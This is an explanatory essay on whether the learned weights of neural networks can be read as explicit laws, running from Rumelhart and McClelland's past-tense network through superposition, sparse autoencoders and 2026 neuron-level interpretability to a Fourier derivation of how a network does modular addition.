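# Can the Learned Weights of Generative Models Be Read as Explicit Laws?

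## What it would mean to read weights as a law

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples used to build it. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, a part of a word or a symbol) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most image generators work by removing noise, or random speckle. During training, software adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to estimate the added noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate in many small steps.

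Both kinds of model are neural networks. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation but not the numbers in it. The smallest part, the neuron or unit, multiplies each number that comes in by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. A two-layer network computes *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁ *x*)) from an input *x*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers and *g* is the simple function. The weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Transformers, the design behind current language models, add attention, which computes at each position in the text how much to draw on every earlier position and mixes their information in those proportions. Griffiths,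 Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this to how a conventional computer looks things up in memory.

Training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. A formula measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, how this error would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats over a vast number of examples. The largest networks have trillions of weights. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, observed that the weights play the part of the program in an ordinary computer. Unlike a program, which a programmer can read, the weights were not written by anyone.

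### One rule, written and learned

English speakers form the regular past tense by adding an extra syllable after a final *t* or *d* (*sweated*), a *t* sound after any other unvoiced consonant (*walked*), and a *d* sound after everything else (*jogged*). This one-sentence rule has a named variable, the verb's last sound, and it covers newly invented verbs. Grammars, logic and program code are all symbolic systems of this sort, in that they combine discrete elements by stated rules.

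*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, described a network that did the same job without such a rule. It took in a verb's sound as a pattern over 460 units, each standing for a combination of phonetic features in three neighbouring sounds, and produced the past tense as a pattern over another 460. A weight linked each input unit to each output unit, giving 211,600 weights, all initially zero. For each training verb, the program compared the output with the correct past tense. If an output unit was wrong, the program raised or lowered the weights to it from the active input units by one, a simple method related to gradient descent.

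Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training. It got over 90 percent of the phonetic features right. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense exceeded their threshold for response strength, and no form with the wrong one of the three regular endings did. The network also produced *membled* as a past tense of *mail*. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule describes the hexagons, but the hexagons form because balls of wax press on each other, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the wax.

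The same chapter contains a network small enough to read. It has eight input units, eight output units and 64 weights, and it learns a rule called the rule of 78. Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output repeats the first two choices and swaps 7 and 8, so the input 2-4-7 should give 2-4-8. Such a network can accurately store at most eight unrelated input-output pairs. It learned all 18 pairs that fit the rule, because the right answers to some of them follow from the answers to others.

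The rule is visible in the table of weights. Each of the first six outputs has a weight near +60 from the input with its own number and weights near −37 from the other two inputs in its group. Input 7 has a weight near −50 to output 7 and near +50 to output 8. Weights between groups are small. Then Rumelhart and McClelland added an exception, 1-4-7 giving 1-4-7, and the table became harder to read because this one case out of 18 changed a good part of it. To get the exception right, the network needed strong positive weights from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7, and then further changes to keep its responses to similar patterns, such as 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, correct.

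### The quarrel over rules

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule may only describe the language, with no counterpart in the speaker's head. Pinker and Prince replied twice in 1988. *On Language and Connectionism* listed eight failings of the past-tense network, including that it could not represent certain words and that it could learn rules no human language has. The second of these is more serious, because a model that can learn such rules does not explain why languages have the rules they do. In a later letter, *Harnad's questions, longer version*, Pinker and Prince denied ever claiming that such networks cannot in principle learn the past-tense rule. They wanted to know whether people learn it that way.

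Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a more general objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. They argued that a mind has this symmetry automatically if it assembles thoughts from reusable parts, but not if it is just a network of weighted connections. They concluded that networks could at most describe the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

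Smolensky rejected that conclusion without giving up on rules. In his view, only an account at the level of units and weights can be both complete and precise. An account in terms of the concepts people consciously use is still possible, but it will be incomplete, informal, or approximate. Pinker and Prince argued against this kind of position that a program describes a computer exactly at one level, just as an account of its chips does at another. They also allowed for a middle case, in which a network does contain symbols and operations, but ones that nobody would have proposed from studying the language alone. A law found in a network may therefore have unfamiliar variables.

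Behaviour alone is no longer enough to show that a system uses symbols because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, large language models now do most of what once counted as proof of symbols in the head. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data. They argue that a grammar can correctly describe the problem a system solves even if the mechanism inside only closely approximates the solution. Finding out what the mechanism does requires examining the network's internals. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They report that a single equation built from symbols and their positions (a tensor product representation) can replace the process by which a network encodes its input.

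### What the law is a law of

"The network follows a law" can be a claim about the weights, the function they compute, or the network's behaviour. People easily confuse these claims.

The rule-of-78 table supports the claim about weights, because someone could delete its 64 numbers and approximately reconstruct them from the description above. Few networks have weights that are this easy to describe, but a messy table is little evidence of a complicated function. Swapping two neurons in a middle layer, along with all their connections, changes the table but leaves the function exactly the same. Weights with no visible pattern may therefore still compute something that can be written in one line.

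The claim about the function is that a short statement gives the outputs of the network, or of some part of it. Without the word "short", the claim would be true of every network, because every network is already a formula. Rumelhart and McClelland remark that one could regard their whole network as a single large rule for making past tenses, but that rule has 211,600 constants.

The claim about behaviour is much weaker. A regularity describes one feature of the outputs and can have exceptions. For example, "It puts the right ending on most regular verbs" is true of the past-tense network, although it doesn't predict the output *membled*.

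A law of the network can also be confused with the law behind its data. The past-tense network gave seven of the unfamiliar verbs a double ending, such as *typted* for *type*, and in all seven the correct ending was a plain *t* sound. This is a fairly clear regularity of the network, but it isn't a rule of English. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes model-directed readings, meant to explain how a network gets its outputs, from world-directed readings, which treat its insides as a description of what it was trained on. One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation energy of materials. The researchers who built it saw that the first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and took this as a sign that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede thinks the observation doesn't justify that conclusion.

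### Five tests

A proposed law can fit a network for bad reasons. Five tests help to sort the cases:

1. The law is short. It has far fewer constants and special clauses than the part it describes has weights. A list of every input with its output would fit perfectly and explain nothing.
2. It can stand in for the part it describes. Take that part out, compute its output from the law, and the rest of the network should carry on almost as before. McCoy and colleagues put their equation's vectors in place of the network's own encodings and found the behaviour largely unchanged.
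3. It predicts what happens under intervention. McCoy and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which a clever doctor helped a lawyer, then edited the internal vector so that, by their equation, *clever* belonged to the lawyer. The model went on as if it had read the sentence that way.
4. It holds on inputs that played no part in finding it. In the same work, an equation fitted without any sentence that had *scientist* as its subject still worked on sentences that did.
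5. It beats chance and rival readings. A large network offers so many activations, and algebra so many formulas, that some pair will match by luck. The same search on a network with random weights should do clearly worse, and so should other laws of similar length.

The last test is the easiest to skip. Duede describes a heat map of the pixels that matter when a network labels a photograph as an eagle. A map that highlights the beak, the eyes and the white head can fit several explanations. The network may recognise eagles by those features, but the units that stay inactive may matter just as much to the label, and image classifiers often rely on accidents of the photographs, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife pictures.

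### How exact a law has to be

The case for strictness starts from Pinker and Prince's remark about programs. If a network really runs a rule, the rule should be exactly right at its own level, and a rule that is right nine times in ten describes something similar but different. An approximate law also does not predict the rare failures, which are often what the user most needs to foresee.

However, people would fail a requirement of exactness. When the psychologist Jean Berko asked young children for the past tense of invented verbs, they gave the regular form only 51 percent of the time, a figure that Rumelhart and McClelland cite in defence of their network. Physics also makes good use of laws that hold under idealised conditions. A looser standard seems reasonable provided the law comes with an error rate and a stated range of inputs. The range matters because an account can fail outside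 it. For example, Griffiths and colleagues mention a well-known circuit in a language model, a set of parts that together work out who received the drink in sentences like "John gave a drink to …". They note that the account of this circuit fails when the syntax changes slightly.

Duede would lower expectations further for any reading of a network's parts. Duede first compares two kinds of scientific model. In a simple regression, nearly every term stands for something measurable in the world. A lattice gas automaton simulates a flowing liquid with a flat grid, discrete time steps and a few update rules. It reproduces large-scale flow well enough to be useful, but anyone who studied the grid to learn what water is made of would be badly misled. Duede calls models of the second kind highly idealised and asks which kind a trained network is.

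A network's inputs and outputs plainly stand for things, such as heights in centimetres, but it is disputed whether the layers in between do too. A common argument that they do is that each layer builds more abstract concepts out of the simpler ones below. Duede replies that we can verify only that each layer applies a function to the results of the last, and that chaining functions is different from combining meanings. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a network confidently wrong, which suggests that meaning can be lost between layers. Another argument is that the meanings are spread over all the units at once. Duede answers that one more training example would then shift every unit's contribution, so no unit would have a fixed meaning to find. Scientists can therefore justifiably treat the whole network as a highly idealised model of its subject, but they would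 need independent evidence to treat it as anything more.

This argument concerns the burden of proof and gives no reason to think that a particular network lacks interpretable parts. The rule-of-78 table is a small network in which nearly every weight can be clearly interpreted. The argument also applies most strongly to single units, and a law's variables could instead be patterns across many units. Smolensky expected this, and it would follow from the superposition hypothesis, on which networks overlap more features than they have neurons. Duede's demand for independent evidence is still fair, and the intervention test partly meets it. If an edit based on a law has the predicted effect, that is a reason to believe the law without assuming that the parts had meanings to begin with. This evidence covers only the network's own workings, so a law about the data still needs to be checked against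 the world.

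## Choosing which parts of a network to read

The rule-of-78 table is readable because every weight in it joins two labelled units. A weight near +50 from input 7 to output 8 makes sense to anyone who knows what input 7 and output 8 stand for. In a deep network, most weights join units that nobody has labelled, so a reader can learn from a single weight only that one unknown quantity counts for or against another. Even the weight's size can be arbitrary. If a neuron turns negative sums into zero and passes positive sums on unchanged, doubling all its incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones does not change the network's outputs.

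A law therefore needs larger parts of the network as its variables. The main candidates are neurons, features that a second network extracts from the neurons' activations, and groups of weights that act together. Many researchers gave up on neurons in the early 2020s, and in 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

### What a neuron does in a language model

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text. Each layer adds the output of attention to this vector, then adds the output of a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the MLP blocks together contain about 459,000 neurons.

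Each of these neurons has three lists of 4,096 weights, *g*, *u* and *w*. If *x* is the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size, the neuron's activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. SiLU is a smooth function whose output is near zero for very negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always contributes the same vector, scaled up or down or reversed, because *w* never changes.

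There is a mathematical reason to start with neurons, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Someone could use a random table of numbers to scramble the vectors that stand for words as they enter a network, then undo the scrambling in the next set of weights. The network would behave identically, but each position in the vectors would now mean something different, so there is little reason to ask what any one position means. The same scrambling can't be undone for neurons, because the network applies a function such as SiLU to each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call coordinates like these a privileged basis, and add that having one makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means but doesn't guarantee an answer.

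### Superposition, and why researchers left neurons

Early attempts to read individual neurons were discouraging because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

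The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, with the directions overlapping a little. This works if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, suppose a network stores two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, as the single number *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It can recover the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0, it recovers both exactly. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, then *h* is 0.1 and the network recovers 0.1 and 0 instead. But if each feature is present in one input out of 100, independently of the other, they occur together and cause such errors in only one input out of 10,000 on average.

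Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition like this. They trained small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then recover them, penalising errors on some features more than on others. When the features were usually present, the network kept the five with the largest penalties and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues wrote, however, that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

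If real networks work this way, a law about a single neuron would describe fragments of many unrelated things. Measurements from 2023 seemed to support this. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the *Towards Monosemanticity* model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

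### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Bricken and colleagues responded by training a second network to undo the overlap. Their language model had a single layer with 512 neurons. They ran it on a large body of text, recorded its activations at 8 billion points, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each list of 512 activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In most of their analysis that list had 4,096 features. The approximation is

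*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations and *b* is a fixed offset. Each *d* is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder computes every *f* from *x* with one table of weights followed by ReLU. Training lowers the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f* values. The penalty pushes most *f* values to zero, so only a few features are active for any one input. Bricken and colleagues judged the resulting features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

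The autoencoder only approximates the network's activations. The part it fails to reproduce is an error term that has no interpretation, but the original network may still use it. This error can be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A law stated in these features would describe this weakened version of GPT-4, rather than the original, unless it also described the error.

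The features also have faults. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list two that earlier researchers had documented: splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights, so such features are weak evidence by themselves.

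### Groups of weights, and networks trained to have few

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights, whereas autoencoders split up its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write all of a network's weights as a sum of components and train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights. A few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each should also be simple, which in practice means that it responds to few directions and writes to few directions. The method recovered the mechanisms of small networks in which they were already known, including Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

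This method has an advantage over autoencoders for finding laws, because its components are parts of the network itself. It is still approximate, since someone has to switch off the components that an input supposedly does not need and check how far the output shifts. The first version also needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published later in 2025 by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, introduced a more stable version that needs less compute.

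The alternative is to train a network that is easier to read. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, in the extreme case only one. That removes superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. In the researchers' explanation, four equally common inputs, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs. The average loss, the prediction error that training lowers, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of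 superposition.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited a network's connections instead of its activity. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task did not need, which left a small set of connected units called a circuit. It was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary network with the same loss. One task was to close quoted text in program code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The circuit for this task is close to a rule someone might write down. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

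Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training a readable network also doesn't show how an existing model works, although the team reported early results on using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones.

### The return to neurons in 2026

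Arora and colleagues questioned whether researchers had needed to leave neurons at all. They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the measure *m* is how strongly it favours the right verb form (*have*) over the wrong one (*has*). They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on *m* across 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 pairs that had played no part in the scoring, they computed

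faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron sits at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test and removed the circuit from an otherwise intact model, which should destroy the preference for the right verb.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and autoencoder features needed circuits of about the same size. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders. Researchers had measured the MLP block's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed and the basis is no longer privileged. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Researchers had also estimated each neuron's effect with a noisy method, and a better one closed the rest of the gap between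 neurons and autoencoder features. The same approach worked on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

This shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of them has a clear meaning. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the stronger claim that individual neurons do have clear meanings. In models like Llama, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

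Cammarata also re-examined the older evidence from InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable. After improvements to the design that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of them were. To test the two theories, Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is right, a smaller network should pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Cammarata reports that the smaller network's neurons covered broader concepts instead, so that one neuron stood for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. On this account, a neuron's odd mixtures come from how it develops during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

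That example also shows why the 90 percent figure is uncertain. Someone who saw only the final list of texts that activate the neuron might well conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. Cammarata says that the number depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as "one thing", and recommends treating it as a rough guide. The figure also does not refute the toy experiments. In their basic form, each feature appeared independently of the others, so a neuron had no related features to group, whereas real data contain many.

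Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied the experiments a month later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. A shared expert is always on. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

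They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, AI agents described each neuron in ordinary language. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is more impressive, because someone who knows only that a neuron is about Colorado can already rule out most random text.

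Anthropic published a third line of evidence later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Most earlier work had looked at what activates a neuron, but this paper looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated the added vector into words with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a change inside the network makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

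In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which answers an old worry that each layer encodes meaning in its own way. Facts were harder to read because the model retrieves each one along several paths, so it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons on those paths generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow the paths.

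### Objections

The first critics had only Cammarata's essay to judge from. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their responses from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

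Potts's first complaint has weakened somewhat since November, because there are now experiments to debate. Hilton's complaint is as strong as before. Researchers could name a job for 90 percent of a model's neurons and still understand almost none of its computation, because they couldn't say how those jobs combine to produce an answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) later tested the sparsity result on 23 other open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew much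 faster than the share shrank.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also found the 7.8 percent figure flattering. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share they kept to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brings it down to 12 percent for the same loss. Part of the tidiness may come from the router, too. Neurons in an expert look selective partly because the expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look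 almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model from the original experiment, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These counts are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only a preference between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai had to preserve the model's predictions about whatever came next in ordinary text. A short account of one narrow behaviour may therefore exist even when a model's full processing of a single token involves hundreds of thousands of neurons.

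testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem, which is that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used. The post proposes trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to pick up from the prompt itself. Those are the situations in which people most want to know what a model will do, and a description that works on ordinary text could easily fail there.

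Even for practical purposes, neurons are not always the best choice. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Anthropic's interpretability team has put less weight on complete decomposition of any kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring for problems that do not show up in a model's written reasoning.

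### Why a describable neuron is not yet a law

A short description such as "active on text about Colorado" can serve as a law only if it can replace the part it describes, so it must give a number for each token. Tigges and colleagues tested this by switching a neuron off and putting in activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that their method could have repaired, and only where the neuron was strongly active. That is a respectable result for an English sentence that replaces thousands of weights, but it applies to one neuron at a time. If someone replaced every neuron in a layer this way, the errors might cancel out or build up through the later layers, and we can't tell which from the single-neuron figure.

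A law for a neuron has to specify both when the neuron becomes active and what it then adds. The second part is easier because the added vector is fixed, but an automatic description of the John neuron's inputs left it out.

Describing individual neurons doesn't explain how they combine. In the rule-of-78 network, the units had labels from the start, and the law was in the pattern of weights between them. Descriptions of neurons supply the labels for a much larger network, but someone still has to find the pattern. A million separate descriptions would also fail the requirement of brevity, unless a few general statements covered many of them.

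This account also leaves out attention. A neuron works on the vector at one position and cannot move information from another word. Attention kept running when Arora and colleagues set most neurons to their averages. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention must carry the plural from *secretaries* to the verb's position, past another noun that could also have supplied a number. A law of agreement for Llama would have to specify how attention selects the right noun, which a description of the 200 neurons would not include.

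## Reading a formula directly from the weights

In a network with one hidden layer, every weight connects a hidden neuron to a labelled input or output. A reader can list a neuron's weights in the order of those labels and look for a pattern. The clearest success of this kind is with addition modulo *p*, where the count starts again from 0 on reaching *p*, like the hours on a clock. With *p* = 23, 7 + 20 gives 4, because 27 is 4 more than 23.

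Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the first detailed account of how a trained network does this. Their network was a one-layer transformer with *p* = 113, and it turned addition into rotation. It represented a number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, then combined two numbers using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

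and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, it scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is right. It did this at five frequencies, or values of *w*. The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

These waves accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of numbers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the waves, the loss fell. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss, while deleting the others did not.

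According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, earlier work had not fully explained how a network combines many such neurons to produce one right answer. They worked this out for a simpler network.

### Finding the waves

He and colleagues' network has 23 input units, 512 hidden neurons and 23 output units, with 23,552 weights in total. The numbers *x* and *y* each switch on one input unit. Each neuron adds its weight from *x* to its weight from *y*, applies ReLU to the total, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. The score for an answer is the sum of these products across all 512 neurons.

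For each neuron, He and colleagues applied a discrete Fourier transform to the 23 input weights. This rewrites a list of 23 numbers as a constant plus 11 cosine waves. The first wave completes one cycle over the list, the second completes two, and so on up to 11. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its height, and a phase, which is how far it has shifted along the list. The transform works on any list, even a random one, so being able to write the weights as waves proves nothing. The discovery was that each trained neuron had one wave with a large magnitude and ten with magnitudes near zero. The same was true of its output weights, at the same frequency. Cosine curves with these magnitudes and phases passed almost exactly through the weights:

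input weight from number *j* = α cos(ω*j* + φ)

output weight to answer *j* = β cos(ω*j* + 2φ)

Here α and β are the magnitudes, φ is the input phase, and ω is 2π*k*/23 for a wave that completes *k* cycles. The output phase is always twice the input phase, so four numbers replace each neuron's 46 weights. Across the table, all 11 frequencies occur, α and β hardly vary between neurons, and the phases at each frequency spread evenly around the circle.

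### Why the waves add

The derivation is easier if each neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU. To justify this, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with squares, fourth powers and absolute values. It fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, when the neurons cubed their totals or passed them on unchanged.

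With squaring, one neuron adds this to the score for answer *j*:

α²β · cos(ω*j* + 2φ) · [cos(ω*x* + φ) + cos(ω*y* + φ)]²

(He and colleagues print the constant as αβ², but the squaring applies to the input weights. This changes nothing else.) Multiplying out the square gives

1 + cos(ω(*x* − *y*)) + cos(ω(*x* + *y*) + 2φ) + ½ cos(2ω*x* + 2φ) + ½ cos(2ω*y* + 2φ)

Now take the average over all neurons with the same frequency, whose phases spread evenly around the circle. The first two terms do not contain φ. Multiplied by cos(ω*j* + 2φ), they are positive as often as negative and average to zero. The other three terms contain 2φ, and so does the output weight. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum. In the difference, 2φ cancels. In the sum it becomes 4φ, which averages to zero. What remains is

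½ cos(ω(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + ¼ cos(ω(2*x* − *j*)) + ¼ cos(ω(2*y* − *j*))

The doubled phase in the output weights makes this cancellation possible. Cubing fails because odd powers produce only odd multiples of φ, which can't cancel 2φ. ReLU works because it equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the absolute value term remains after the first term averages out.

The last step is to add up the cosines for the 11 frequencies. When the number that multiplies ω is a multiple of 23, including 0, all 11 cosines equal 1 and sum to 11. Otherwise they sum to −½, because the cosines of 23 evenly spaced points on a circle add up to 0. One of those 23 cosines is 1, and the other 22 form 11 equal pairs.

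For *x* = 7 and *y* = 20, the three terms peak at 4 (the right answer), at 14 (twice 7) and at 17 (twice 20, less 23). Up to a constant factor, the scores are:

| Answer *j* | *x* + *y* term | 2*x* term | 2*y* term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 5.25 |
| 14 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −0.125 | 2.375 |
| 17 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 2.75 | 2.375 |
| Any other | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

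This agrees with the general formula that He and colleagues proved, in which the score is proportional to −1, plus *p*/2 if *j* is *x* + *y*, plus *p*/4 if *j* is 2*x*, and plus *p*/4 if *j* is 2*y*, with these values of *j* taken modulo *p*. For *p* = 23 that gives 10.5, 4.75, 4.75 and −1, exactly double the scores in the table. He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function. A perfect indicator would be 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else, without the false peaks at 2*x* and 2*y*.

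The false peaks lower the network's confidence but do not cause mistakes, because the right answer still gets the highest score. The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so the scores in the table would give the right answer a probability of 85 percent. If larger weights made every score four times as big, the probability would be 99.998 percent.

The peaks at 2*x* and 2*y* arise because *x* and *y* use the same input weights. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network in which each input has its own weights, with independent phases. In that network the 2*x* and 2*y* terms average out too, leaving only the peak at *x* + *y*.

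### How closely a trained network follows the formula

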